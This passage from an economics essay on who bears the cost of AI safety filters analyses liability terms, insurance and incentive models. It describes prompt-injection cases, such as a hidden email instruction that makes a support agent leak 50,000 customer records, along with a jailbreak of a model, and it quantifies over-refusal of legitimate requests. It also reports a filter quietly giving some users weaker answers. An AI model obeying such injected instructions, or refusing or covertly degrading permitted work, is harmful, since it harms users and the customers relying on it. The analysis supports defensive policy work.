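Suppose an ordinary spam message wastes 3 cents of someone's time and a lost legitimate email costs $5. The filter should then block only messages that are at least 99.4% likely to be spam. For an AI request, take the earlier estimate of $10.80 for a false refusal and suppose that a harmful answer would do $1 million of damage. The filter should now block anything with more than about a 1 in 93,000 chance of being harmful. (Some email is dangerous too. One phishing message can let a thief into a company, and a filter should treat anything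 that looks like phishing far more strictly than an advertisement.)

AI labs can copy the 2024 email rules only up to a point, because some misuse of AI doesn't require volume. Email reputation works because a spammer needs to send millions of messages, and complaints arrive long before the campaign makes a profit. An AI lab could relax its filters for accounts with a long clean record, which would burden honest users much less than a passport check. This would work against misuse that needs volume, such as writing scam messages, but it would be risky for weapons research, where someone could behave well for a year and need only one answer.

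## Who bears the loss when a defence fails

Suppose a travel company pays a lab $60,000 a year for the model behind an agent that answers customers' emails. One email contains a hidden instruction, the filter misses it, and the agent sends 50,000 customer records to a stranger. The company spends $800,000 on investigators, lawyers and compensation, and loses another $300,000 in profit as customers leave. (The figures are invented.)

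Here the loss falls on the API customer and its end users. After a jailbreak it often falls on a third party, such as a pensioner who has never used AI but loses their savings to a scammer with a jailbroken model. In both cases the lab also has to repair the safeguard and may lose customers. It bears part of anyone else's loss only if a contract or law makes it pay.

### What the contracts cover

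Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence. They also exclude lost profits and data. The travel company could recover at most $60,000 of its $1.1 million, or about 5%. It would first have to show that Anthropic had broken an obligation, which is difficult because Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise it will be error-free.

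The cap depends on what a customer spends on the model, which may have little to do with how much damage the model could cause. If a start-up has paid $500 since it joined, its cap is $500, no matter how many records its agent can read.

One reasonable argument for caps is that, without them, careful customers would pay for careless ones. If one customer in a hundred had a $1.1 million leak each year and the lab had to cover it, the lab would need to charge every customer about $11,000 more a year. But with a cap this low, the lab bears almost none of the loss when its own filter is at fault.

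The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay when an outsider sues the other side. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, such as copyright. The customer's indemnity covers claims related to its inputs or to prohibited uses of the model. If the travel company's customers sued Anthropic, the malicious email might count as one of the company's inputs, because its agent submitted the text to the model. The company could then owe Anthropic's legal costs and damages as well as its own, unless the claim arose from Anthropic's breach or wrongdoing. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities.

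Anthropic can also suspend an account if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, and it accepts no liability for business the customer loses as a result. A hijacked agent could therefore lead to a suspension that takes the customer's whole product offline.

OpenAI's terms are similar. Its current business agreement took effect in January 2026 and includes a liability cap tied to 12 months of spending, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The May 2025 version required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to any application they had built on its models. That is broader than Anthropic's clause because it would apply whether or not a stranger's email counted as an input.

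That version allowed claims for lost profits if OpenAI failed to maintain its promised security measures, though the overall cap still applied. The exception might help a customer if thieves broke into OpenAI's servers, but probably not if a hijacked agent leaked data through access the customer had given it.

OpenAI's terms for US government customers, approved in April 2026, don't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, because US law generally prevents federal agencies from making open-ended promises to pay. The terms also remove the cap on OpenAI's liability for deaths and injuries caused by its negligence. OpenAI can evidently do business on both conditions, but an ordinary company has less power to insist on them.

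Google addresses hijacked agents most directly. Google Cloud added terms for agentic services in April 2025, and by July 2026 its terms made the customer "solely responsible" for what an agent does. The customer must also supervise the agent and decide what data and systems it can reach. Google will defend customers if a model's output infringes someone's copyright, but an agent's actions don't count as output under these terms. In October, according to ConductAtlas, Google extended the customer's own indemnity to breaches involving AI agents.

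Customers who change or switch off Google's safety filters are responsible for the result and can lose Google's protection against copyright claims. Google limits its liability to $25,000 for features it hasn't fully released. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for test versions, so a company that gives an experimental agent access to real customer data takes on nearly all the risk.

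Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer that generates text or code with Azure OpenAI must keep the jailbreak filter on, instruct the model to avoid infringement, test its product and save the results. If a copyright holder sues, the customer must prove that it did all this before Microsoft will defend it.

The customer therefore has to accept the jailbreak filter's false refusals to keep its copyright protection. That protection doesn't apply if the filter misses an attack and the agent leaks data. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* also required human oversight, limits on inputs and outputs, and thorough testing, as appropriate to the application. The customer pays for these measures and bears most of the loss if they fail.

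### Product liability in Europe

A contract can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it, and European product law also overrides contract terms that exclude liability to consumers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

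Several provisions suit failed defences. Courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. A maker can't reduce what it owes because a hacker also contributed to the damage. Makers remain responsible for defects caused by their updates or by a failure to provide necessary security updates. If a travel app and the model inside it are both defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

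However, the directive covers a narrow range of losses. Only people, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

| What happens | Covered by the directive? | Other ways to recover the loss |
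|---|---|---|
| A hijacked assistant deletes someone's family photos | Yes | |
| It sends their savings to a thief | No | Bank refund rules, if they apply |
| It leaks their medical records | Only for psychological harm that a doctor would recognise | Data-protection law |
| The travel company loses $1.1 million | No | The contract, up to the cap, or insurance |
| A jailbroken model helps someone injure a stranger | Yes, if the stranger can prove a defect and its effect | A claim against the attacker |

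Savings are probably the most common of these losses. In many countries, a bank must refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, but it isn't clear whether this rule applies when the customer allowed an AI assistant to spend money and someone else tricked it into making the payment.

Under EU data-protection law, people whose records are leaked can claim compensation, including for distress, from whoever was responsible for handling the records. In the example, that would usually be the travel company, which would then have little chance of recovering the money from the lab.

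Even the stranger with a covered injury may struggle to win. A court might accept that every model can be jailbroken and that one successful jailbreak doesn't make a model defective. The stranger would also have to show that the attacker couldn't have done the same thing with a search engine or another model. The directive helps a little by allowing courts to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect when the technical details make proof excessively difficult.

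The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each country's own law.

### Duties without compensation

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. Software that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list, so the duty covers systems like the recruiter's one that David C described, in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV. The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, which is often the lab's API customer.

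The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

Since August 2025, labs with the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Victims get none of that money, but the Product Liability Directive can help them in court. Under it, a judge will presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

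The United States has no comparable federal law, and much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

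These cases are mostly about the chatbot's replies to its own users and OpenAI's statements to the public. If the states win, they may obtain penalties and changes to the product. A company whose agent was hijacked, or a stranger defrauded by a jailbreaker, would probably get nothing from that.

One private case comes closer to the question of who pays after a jailbreak. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. In its answer, OpenAI noted that its terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures. If courts accept that argument, users bear the loss whenever they bypass a safeguard. The argument is weak if the lab knew that ordinary users, including teenagers, could easily do so, and it has no force against third parties, who never agreed to the terms.

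### What insurers will cover

The travel company could insure itself against the part of the loss it can't recover from the lab. Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so it's open to dispute whether they cover it. A cyber policy might pay for the investigation after a leak, and a general liability policy might pay if a customer were hurt.

Some insurers have begun to remove that cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes injuries and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. It would apply to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great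 American had also asked regulators to let them offer AI exclusions.

Insurers are cautious partly because a single flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the actual cost will usually be within about $2 million of that. If the companies all have their losses in the same year, because one jailbreak or injection technique works against all of them, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. A premium of $1,000 per company covers the average cost in both cases, but only a very large insurer could pay $1 billion in one year.

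Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI and check the customer's system first. Armilla, whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model and pays if the model later performs much worse than it did in the assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance for AI agents to a standard called AIUC-1, which includes testing against attacks.

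Requirements like these matter only if someone checks them. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers alleged that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the manufacturer without cover. A business that tells its insurer that a person approves every payment its AI agent makes could also lose its cover if an engineer later switches the approvals off.

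Insurance helps the travel company more than it helps the pensioner. Scammers don't buy liability insurance, and a fraud victim can collect from someone else's liability policy only if that policyholder is legally responsible.

### How banks handled cash-machine fraud

Banks faced a similar question when customers began reporting withdrawals they said they hadn't made. The bank's records showed somebody had used the right card and PIN. Either the customer was mistaken or lying, or the bank's security had failed.

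In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, compared how American and British banks dealt with disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove that the customer was wrong. In an early case from 1980, a New York court sided with Dorothy Judd, who had disputed $800 of withdrawals from her Citibank account. The court wasn't prepared to trust the machine over a credible witness. In Britain, banks insisted that their systems were secure, and the customer had to prove otherwise.

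British banks spent more on security than American banks and still had more fraud, even though dishonest customers could claim refunds from American banks, according to *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) by Anderson and Tyler Moore. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among British bank staff, who knew customers' complaints would fail. American banks had to pay for the fraud, so they looked for measures that reduced it, such as cameras at cash machines.

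Many of the failures were easy to fix. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson described thieves who watched people type their PINs and then picked up their discarded receipts. Some banks printed the full account number on the receipt, which was enough to make a working copy of the card. A bank could stop this by printing fewer digits. Its customers could only guard their PINs and keep their receipts, and most didn't know the receipts were dangerous.

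Customers also had little chance of proving what had happened, because the banks held the records. In 1992, John Munden, a British police officer, complained to his building society about six withdrawals. He was convicted of attempted fraud, but won his appeal in 1996 after the building society refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

This comparison is good evidence that the rules on who pays can matter more than the amount spent on security. British banks had large security budgets but little reason to find out whether the money was well spent. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, since the two countries also differed in their banks and their criminals.

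Current AI contracts are closer to the British approach. The lab knows how its filter works and how often similar attacks have succeeded, while the customer bears nearly all the loss and would have trouble proving the filter was at fault. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the travel company decides what its agent can do, whereas a bank's customers had no control over the cash machine.

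### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often put a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Lawyers and economists call this party the "least-cost avoider".

Several parties can often prevent the same loss. If the travel company can prevent a leak for $1,000 and the lab would have to spend $100,000, it is wasteful for the lab to do it. Another premise of the argument is that people take precautions when they would otherwise have to pay for the damage. The cash-machine comparison supports this premise, at least for large organisations that see many similar losses.

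Calabresi's argument also assumes that the parties can't easily bargain with each other. If they could, the law would matter less, because whoever bore the loss could pay the cheapest avoider to prevent it. A bank with a large contract can negotiate with a lab over security, but legal rules matter most for third parties such as the pensioner, who can't negotiate with every lab whose model a scammer might use.

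Finally, a court has to be able to identify the cheapest avoider, and that party must have enough money to pay. A scammer could prevent the fraud at no cost by not committing it, but many scammers are anonymous, abroad or broke, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects them. The question then becomes who is next best placed to prevent the fraud.

The lab is usually best placed to prevent jailbreaks that produce malware or help with weapons. It trains the model, sees attacks across all its accounts and can change its safeguards for everyone at once. Its classifiers can use as little as about 1% of the computation. The victims have no control over the model, and an API customer sees only the attacks on its own product.

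The lab isn't always the best party to bear the loss, however. Suppose a shopper persuades a store's chatbot to offer a 90% discount. The lab doesn't know which discounts the store allows, but the store can prevent the loss at almost no cost by having its checkout reject any discount above 20%.

Making a lab compensate a fraud victim doesn't prevent much fraud if the scammer could have downloaded an equally useful open-weight model. The developer of that model can't fix copies people already have, so its last chance to prevent misuse is before release. The EU's product liability directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may leave some victims with nobody to sue.

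For prompt injection, it is much less clear who can prevent the loss most cheaply. The lab can train its model to ignore hidden instructions and can filter the text the model reads, but some attacks will still succeed. The travel company can limit the damage by restricting what its agent can do. An agent that answers emails needs to look up one booking at a time, but it doesn't need to export 50,000 records. Removing the export permission might take an engineer an hour and cost $60, and it would have prevented the $1.1 million leak even with the same faulty filter.

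End users can sometimes help by checking what the agent is about to do, but someone who approves 50 harmless actions a day will soon stop reading the requests. Users also can't see the hidden instruction that caused a suspicious action. It is reasonable to ask them to confirm large payments, but not to blame them for every attack they miss.

Google's rule that customers are solely responsible for their agents is partly right, because customers are best placed to decide what an agent may do. But they can't inspect or retrain a model that misreads an email. When a lab sells a finished assistant directly to the public, it also chooses the default permissions, so there is a strong argument that it should bear most of the loss.

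### The case for sharing the loss

When two parties can each reduce a loss, putting all of it on one gives the other no direct reason to act. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same lab's model in their agents, and prompt injection costs each of them an average of $10,000 a year. A better filter would cost the lab $800,000 a year and prevent 60% of these losses. Tighter permissions would cost each company $1,000 a year and prevent 70% of the remaining losses.

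| Who bears the losses | Precautions worth taking for those who pay | Spending on precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies | Tighter permissions | $1.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |
| The lab | Better filter | $0.8 million | $4.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Half each | Both | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |

If the companies bear everything, the lab saves nothing by improving its filter. If the lab bears everything, the companies have no reason to tighten their permissions. With an equal split, the filter saves the lab $900,000 and tighter permissions save each company $1,400, so both precautions are worth their cost. (The example leaves out the business that the lab might lose after an attack, and the effect of liability on how often its filter refuses legitimate requests.)

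The companies could also solve the problem by paying for the filter themselves. It would save each of them $1,800 a year and cost $800. But they would need to know that the new filter stops 60% of attacks, and they can't easily check that before or after they buy it.

British banks now share some fraud losses in this way. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most people who were tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Previously, the receiving bank had little financial reason to look for accounts criminals were using, although it was best able to find them.

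The drawback of a fixed split is that each side gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. If tighter permissions cost $2,000 per company in the example, they would still be worthwhile, since they prevent $2,800 of losses. But a company that bore half the losses would save only $1,400, so it wouldn't tighten them.

The loss can instead depend on who failed to take a particular precaution. In October 2015, the major card networks in the United States changed who paid when criminals used counterfeit cards in shops. If the bank had issued a card with a chip but the shop couldn't read the chip, the shop paid. Otherwise, the bank usually did. Each side could avoid the loss by adopting the technology, and no court had to decide who had been careless.

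A contract could make the customer pay for a successful attack if its AI agent was able to move money or export a database without approval. If the customer had followed the lab's security instructions, the lab would pay, up to a cap well above 12 months' fees. Microsoft's copyright commitment already works roughly like this, giving legal protection to customers who switch on the required filters and keep their test results.

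Prompt injection would be harder to cover. A card reader either accepts chips or doesn't, but a filter that stops 99% of the attacks in a published test may do much worse once attackers have studied the test. The parties would need a tester they both trusted, and it would have to keep changing the attacks.

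## What decides how much protection is deployed

A lab has little reason to make its filter strict if it bears little of the loss from missed attacks, or to make it lenient if it loses little from wrongly refusing people. A simple model shows when these incentives lead a lab away from the choice that would be best for everyone.

### A model of filter strictness

Suppose a lab receives a million requests, of which ten are attacks, and can choose between two settings for its filter. The strict setting wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate requests and misses 5% of attacks. The loose setting wrongly refuses 0.05% and misses 30%. If each false refusal does harm h and each missed attack does damage d, the cost to society is

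(false refusals × h) + (missed attacks × d).

The lab bears only a share α of the harm from false refusals, mainly through lost business. It bears a share β of the damage from attacks, through lawsuits, penalties and lost reputation. Its own cost is therefore

α × (false refusals × h) + β × (missed attacks × d).

Let h be $2, or two minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, and let d be $20,000. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.05. (All these numbers are invented.)

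| Setting | False refusals | Missed attacks, on average | Cost to society | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $5,500 |
| Loose | 500 | 3 | $61,000 | $3,500 |

The strict setting is far better for society, but the lab chooses the loose one. The strict setting stops 2.5 more attacks and causes 4,500 more false refusals. Society would avoid $50,000 of damage at a cost of $9,000, but the lab would avoid only $2,500 of damage and lose $4,500. The lab switches to the strict setting once β exceeds 0.09.

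More generally, the lab prefers the strict setting when

β / α > (extra false refusals × h) / (extra attacks stopped × d),

and the right-hand side is 0.18 in this example. A lab that bore 5% of both costs would choose the strict setting, just as society would, because only the ratio of the shares affects this choice.

The size of the shares still matters when the lab decides whether to build a better filter. Suppose a new filter could miss 5% of attacks and wrongly refuse 0.05% of legitimate requests. Compared with the strict setting, it would save society $9,000 per million requests, but a lab that bears 5% of both costs would save only $450. If the new filter cost $2,000 per million requests to develop and run, the lab wouldn't build it.

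The lab can also be too strict. Suppose a missed attack does only $1,000 of damage, all of which falls on the lab (β = 1), and wrongly refused users have nowhere else to go, so the lab bears little of their loss (α = 0.05). The loose setting now costs society $4,000 and the strict one $10,500. But the lab chooses the strict setting, because it costs the lab $1,000 and the loose one would cost it $3,050.

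These results depend heavily on h and d, which nobody knows precisely. If h were $10.80, the earlier estimate for a programmer, the strict and loose settings in the first example would cost society almost the same amount, $64,000 and $65,400. If attackers blocked by the filter would turn to an open-weight model instead, d should include only the extra damage that the lab's model makes possible.

### Competition and reputation

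Two earlier examples give rough values for the shares. A false refusal that cost a programmer $10.80 cost the lab $2 in lost business, so α is about 0.19. A hijacked agent cost a travel company $1.1 million, but the contract capped the lab's liability at $60,000, so β is about 0.05. For a fraud victim with no contract with the lab, β could be close to zero.

Competition raises α because refused users can leave. It can also keep all the labs too lenient. If every lab were strict, refused users would have nowhere better to go, so no lab would lose many of them. But each lab could then win customers by loosening its own filter. A lab may therefore stay lenient even if it would be happy to be strict when its rivals were too.

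Reputation raises β, but only when people can trace the harm to a particular lab. A pensioner who loses money to a scammer will probably never learn which model wrote the message. But a widely reported jailbreak can cost a lab more than the damage the jailbreak does.

That may have happened to Anthropic in June 2026, after the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5. The technique probably did little harm by itself, since it also worked on weaker models, but *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it prompted US export controls. In the model's terms, β was above 1, so Anthropic had a reason to make its new classifier stricter than the damage alone would justify.

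### Robustness that buyers can't see

Competition could also reward robust filters if customers could recognise them. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* uses economist George Akerlof's used-car example to explain why bad security products often drive out good ones. In the example, a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000.

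A company choosing a model can measure price, speed and false refusals by running its own prompts for a few days, but to measure robustness it needs people who are good at breaking models. When FAR.AI tested four leading models, the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold, a difference customers couldn't have guessed from a price list. Customers are therefore likely to punish a lab for false refusals much more reliably than they reward it for stopping attacks.

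Published tests can help, but it matters who pays for them. Anderson compares two government schemes for evaluating secure computer systems. Under the American "Orange Book", the government tested products it intended to rely on. Under a later European scheme, the vendor paid for the test and could look for the contractor that would ask the fewest questions. Officials could withdraw a contractor's licence, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in every disputed case he had worked on.

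A lab that hires its own red-teamers has a similar conflict of interest when it decides what to publish, although it also needs honest results to fix its filter. Customers could avoid the conflict by paying for tests together. If 1,000 companies split a $500,000 test equally, each would pay $500. But any company could wait for the others to pay and then read the results.

### The cost of users' time

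Labs can also underestimate h, because users' wasted time isn't among their expenses. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, found the same mistake in security experts' advice to the public. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he calculated that one hour of every American internet user's time was worth a combined $2.6 billion, at twice the minimum wage.

Experts advised people to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. Herley estimated that if everyone had spent a minute a day on this, it would have cost $15.9 billion a year, while direct losses from phishing were about $60 million. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each spent ten hours clearing up, an average of just over two minutes per user. Following the advice would have taken each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long.

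In practice, the advice was much less of a burden because most people ignored it. Users can't ignore a filter, so they have no equally easy way to limit the burden it puts on them. They can click "yes" on an agent's approval requests without reading them, but that removes the protection along with the burden.

The same calculation can show when an agent should ask for approval. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 50 actions a day, and reading each request takes five seconds. At $60 an hour, the user's time costs about $1,040 over 250 working days. If the user has a 1% chance each year of losing $20,000 to a hijacked agent, approvals can save at most an average of $200 a year. Asking only about payments and other risky actions, say twice a day, would cost about $42 and might prevent most of the loss.

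Herley's argument works best when the person who loses the time is also the person at risk. A filter that blocks malware mostly protects other people, who would readily accept a stranger losing two minutes to prevent a serious attack. His comparison also uses average losses, which are hard to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### How much a company should spend

A company that runs its own filter also has to decide how much to spend on it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model, in which a company should keep spending until the last dollar spent prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

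Suppose prompt injection will cost a company $400,000 a year on average if it does nothing. If it spends z dollars a year on protection, its expected loss falls to

$400,000 / (1 + z / $100,000).

The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the company's original expected loss. This halves the loss to $200,000, which the company should accept because spending another $100,000 would prevent only about $67,000 more.

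Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of such curves, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The limit exists because each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. For one of the families, spending nothing on a very vulnerable system can be best, because a little money would hardly make it safer.

Managers should be careful about using 37% as a general rule. Mathematicians later extended it to many other curves, but Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed one that meets all the original conditions and justifies spending almost 50%. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can approach 100%. His examples involve threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum. Some threats to AI agents can be removed this way. For example, a hidden instruction can't make an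 agent export the customer database if the agent has no means of exporting it.

The original model also counts only the company's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension that includes other people's losses. Suppose the attacks in the example also cost outsiders $3.2 million a year, and protection reduces that loss in the same proportion. The best amount of spending for society is then $500,000, but the company still spends $100,000, so total costs, including the protection, are $1.9 million instead of $1.1 million.

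Two further assumptions make the model a poor guide to filters against weapons misuse. It treats the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers look for the AI system that is easiest to jailbreak. It also explicitly leaves out catastrophic losses, because a decision-maker facing one should be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

### When each party relies on the others

Several parties can often protect against the same attack, so each may leave the work to someone else. Economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the result depends on how their efforts combine.

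Sometimes protection depends on everyone's total effort. Suppose a lab and an API customer can both reduce the chance that a prompt injection succeeds. A successful attack would cost the customer $1 million and the lab $50,000. A unit of protection costs the customer $5,000 and the lab $1,000, so the customer has $200 at stake for each dollar of that cost and the lab has $50. In Varian's model, the party with more at stake per dollar does all the work, so the customer buys all the protection, although the lab could provide it for a fifth of the price.

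In other cases, security depends on the weakest link. If several labs sell models that can help with the same attack, the attacker can use the least protected one. The lab with the least to gain from security then sets the level for everyone, and each new lab adds another chance that somebody will be careless. The other labs still have a reason to do better than the weakest one, contrary to what Varian's model implies, because people blame the lab whose model an attacker used. A careful lab gains by driving attackers to a rival, even if the victims are no safer.

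Finally, protection may depend only on the best effort, as when a hidden instruction has to get past several filters and one of them catches nearly everything the others would. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of seven safeguards, a single guard model provided almost all the protection. Since extra filters add false refusals, it makes sense for one party to run such a filter and for the others to rely on it. But the party with the most at stake may end up running it even if another could do so more cheaply.

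Protection also depends on who acts first. The lab builds its model and filter before the API customer builds a product on them. Varian shows that when protection depends on total effort, whoever moves first can do nothing and leave the work to the second party. Acting in sequence never produces more protection than acting at the same time, and sometimes produces less.

### Why a weak safety rule can backfire

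A regulator who tries to solve this problem by requiring API customers to make their products safe can make those products less safe if the rule is too weak, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

In the basic model, a lab first sets a product's safety level, and a specialist company, such as an API customer, can then raise it. Revenue rises with the final safety level, and the two companies share it. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so doubling the amount quadruples the cost. The table uses the simplest version, in which revenue equals the final safety level and each company gets half.

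| Rule | Safety the lab provides | Final safety | Lab's profit | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Customer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Customer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 and customer must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the lab and the customer reach a safety level of 0.50. A rule requiring the customer to reach 0.49 lowers safety, even though the product is already safer than that. The lab knows that the customer must reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops spending on safety. The customer then has to provide all of it, makes almost no profit, and stops at 0.49.

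Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule backfires. A rule can't backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have reached without it. A strong rule that applies only to the customer can double safety, but it leaves the customer with no profit.

Rules that bind both the lab and its customer can make both better off. Each would like to promise to spend more on protection if the other did too, but without a rule the customer would save money by breaking its promise after the lab had paid its share. A rule makes the promise credible. This may explain why some companies ask for regulation, though they may also hope it will burden smaller rivals.

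The model assumes customers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when they can't tell how robust it is. If customers paid nothing extra, neither company would spend on safety without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce that spending. The model also assumes the regulator can measure safety exactly.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both labs and the companies that build high-risk products, which is the arrangement that does best in the model. But the duties need to cover the same risk. If recruitment companies had to defend against prompt injection and labs only had to prevent weapons misuse, a lab could still leave the defence against prompt injection to its customers.

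### Cheaper filters and wider use

Labs' decisions offer a rough test of these ideas. The clearest prediction is about computing costs, because the lab pays all of them at first. When a filter becomes cheaper to run, labs should use it on more models, including some where they would bear little of the damage from an attack.

Suppose it costs a lab $10,000 to serve a million requests to a fairly weak model, and each successful attack does $5,000 of damage. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, ten attacks cost a lab with no filter $2,500. The loose filter reduces this to $1,250, including the cost of false refusals. If the filter adds 23.7% to computing costs, as Anthropic's first system did, the total is $3,620 and the lab is better off without it. If it adds 1%, the total is $1,350, so the filter saves the lab money.

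This matches what Anthropic did. Cunningham and colleagues write that the computation required by Sharma and colleagues' system, along with its refusal rate, "limited the deployment viability". After both fell, Anthropic put classifiers on more of its models, and seven of them now return blocks that a customer's software can detect.

But the models also became more capable over the same period, so a missed attack could do more damage. That could explain the wider use of filters even if filters had stayed expensive. The seven models include Haiku 5.5, the smallest in its range, which fits the cost explanation better. This evidence is inconclusive, because a small model in 2026 may be more capable than a flagship from two years earlier.

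### Fable's broad launch

Launching Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter makes sense if a lab expects a missed attack to be extremely damaging and doesn't yet have an accurate classifier. The lab can earn money from the model's other uses and loosen the filter as the classifier improves.

Anderson describes software companies doing the reverse. They release an insecure product early and "get it right by version 3", because the first company to win a market often keeps it. Anthropic may have had the same commercial motive, since waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed its launch. But its early customers got too many refusals rather than too little security.

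Government pressure could also explain the strictness. It is a good explanation for the new cybersecurity classifier in July, which followed the export controls, but a weaker one for the biology filter, which was already broad when Fable launched. Anthropic may still have expected trouble from the government over a more lenient biology filter.

Complaints may explain why Anthropic loosened the filter in August. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change aimed to reduce false positives. It mainly helped the many ordinary users with health questions, and losing them would cost Anthropic more than losing a few toxicologists. But a lab that cared only about preventing harm would also have started with health questions, because they are the least dangerous to answer.

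### Filters that protect the lab

Fable's filters also block attempts to copy the model and some work on developing frontier models, both of which could hurt Anthropic's business. When someone copies its model, Anthropic bears much of the loss, so β is high. The strictness model predicts that a lab will be especially strict in such cases, perhaps stricter than is good for everyone else.

Anderson warns that the real purpose of a security measure is often commercial. Some printer companies put authentication chips in their toner cartridges, and if a customer installed a rival's cartridge, the printer quietly dropped from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch. Fable's original treatment of frontier-model developers was uncomfortably similar, because it gave them weaker answers without telling them.

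Safety is also an argument for these filters, since a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says it restricts some AI development because of the risks of faster progress. Both motives could be genuine, and either would be a reason to deploy the same filter.

The low false-positive rates that Anthropic cites explain its charges for blocked requests better than commercial self-interest does. Protecting trade secrets alone would give it no reason to charge for biology, and if it wanted only to raise money, it would also charge for the many blocks in cybersecurity. Still, an accurate classifier takes investment, and a lab has more reason to invest where it would bear the losses itself.

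### Moonshot's less capable hacker

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't rely on a filter, but it can make the model worse at dangerous tasks before release. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company says rivals the best American models at programming.

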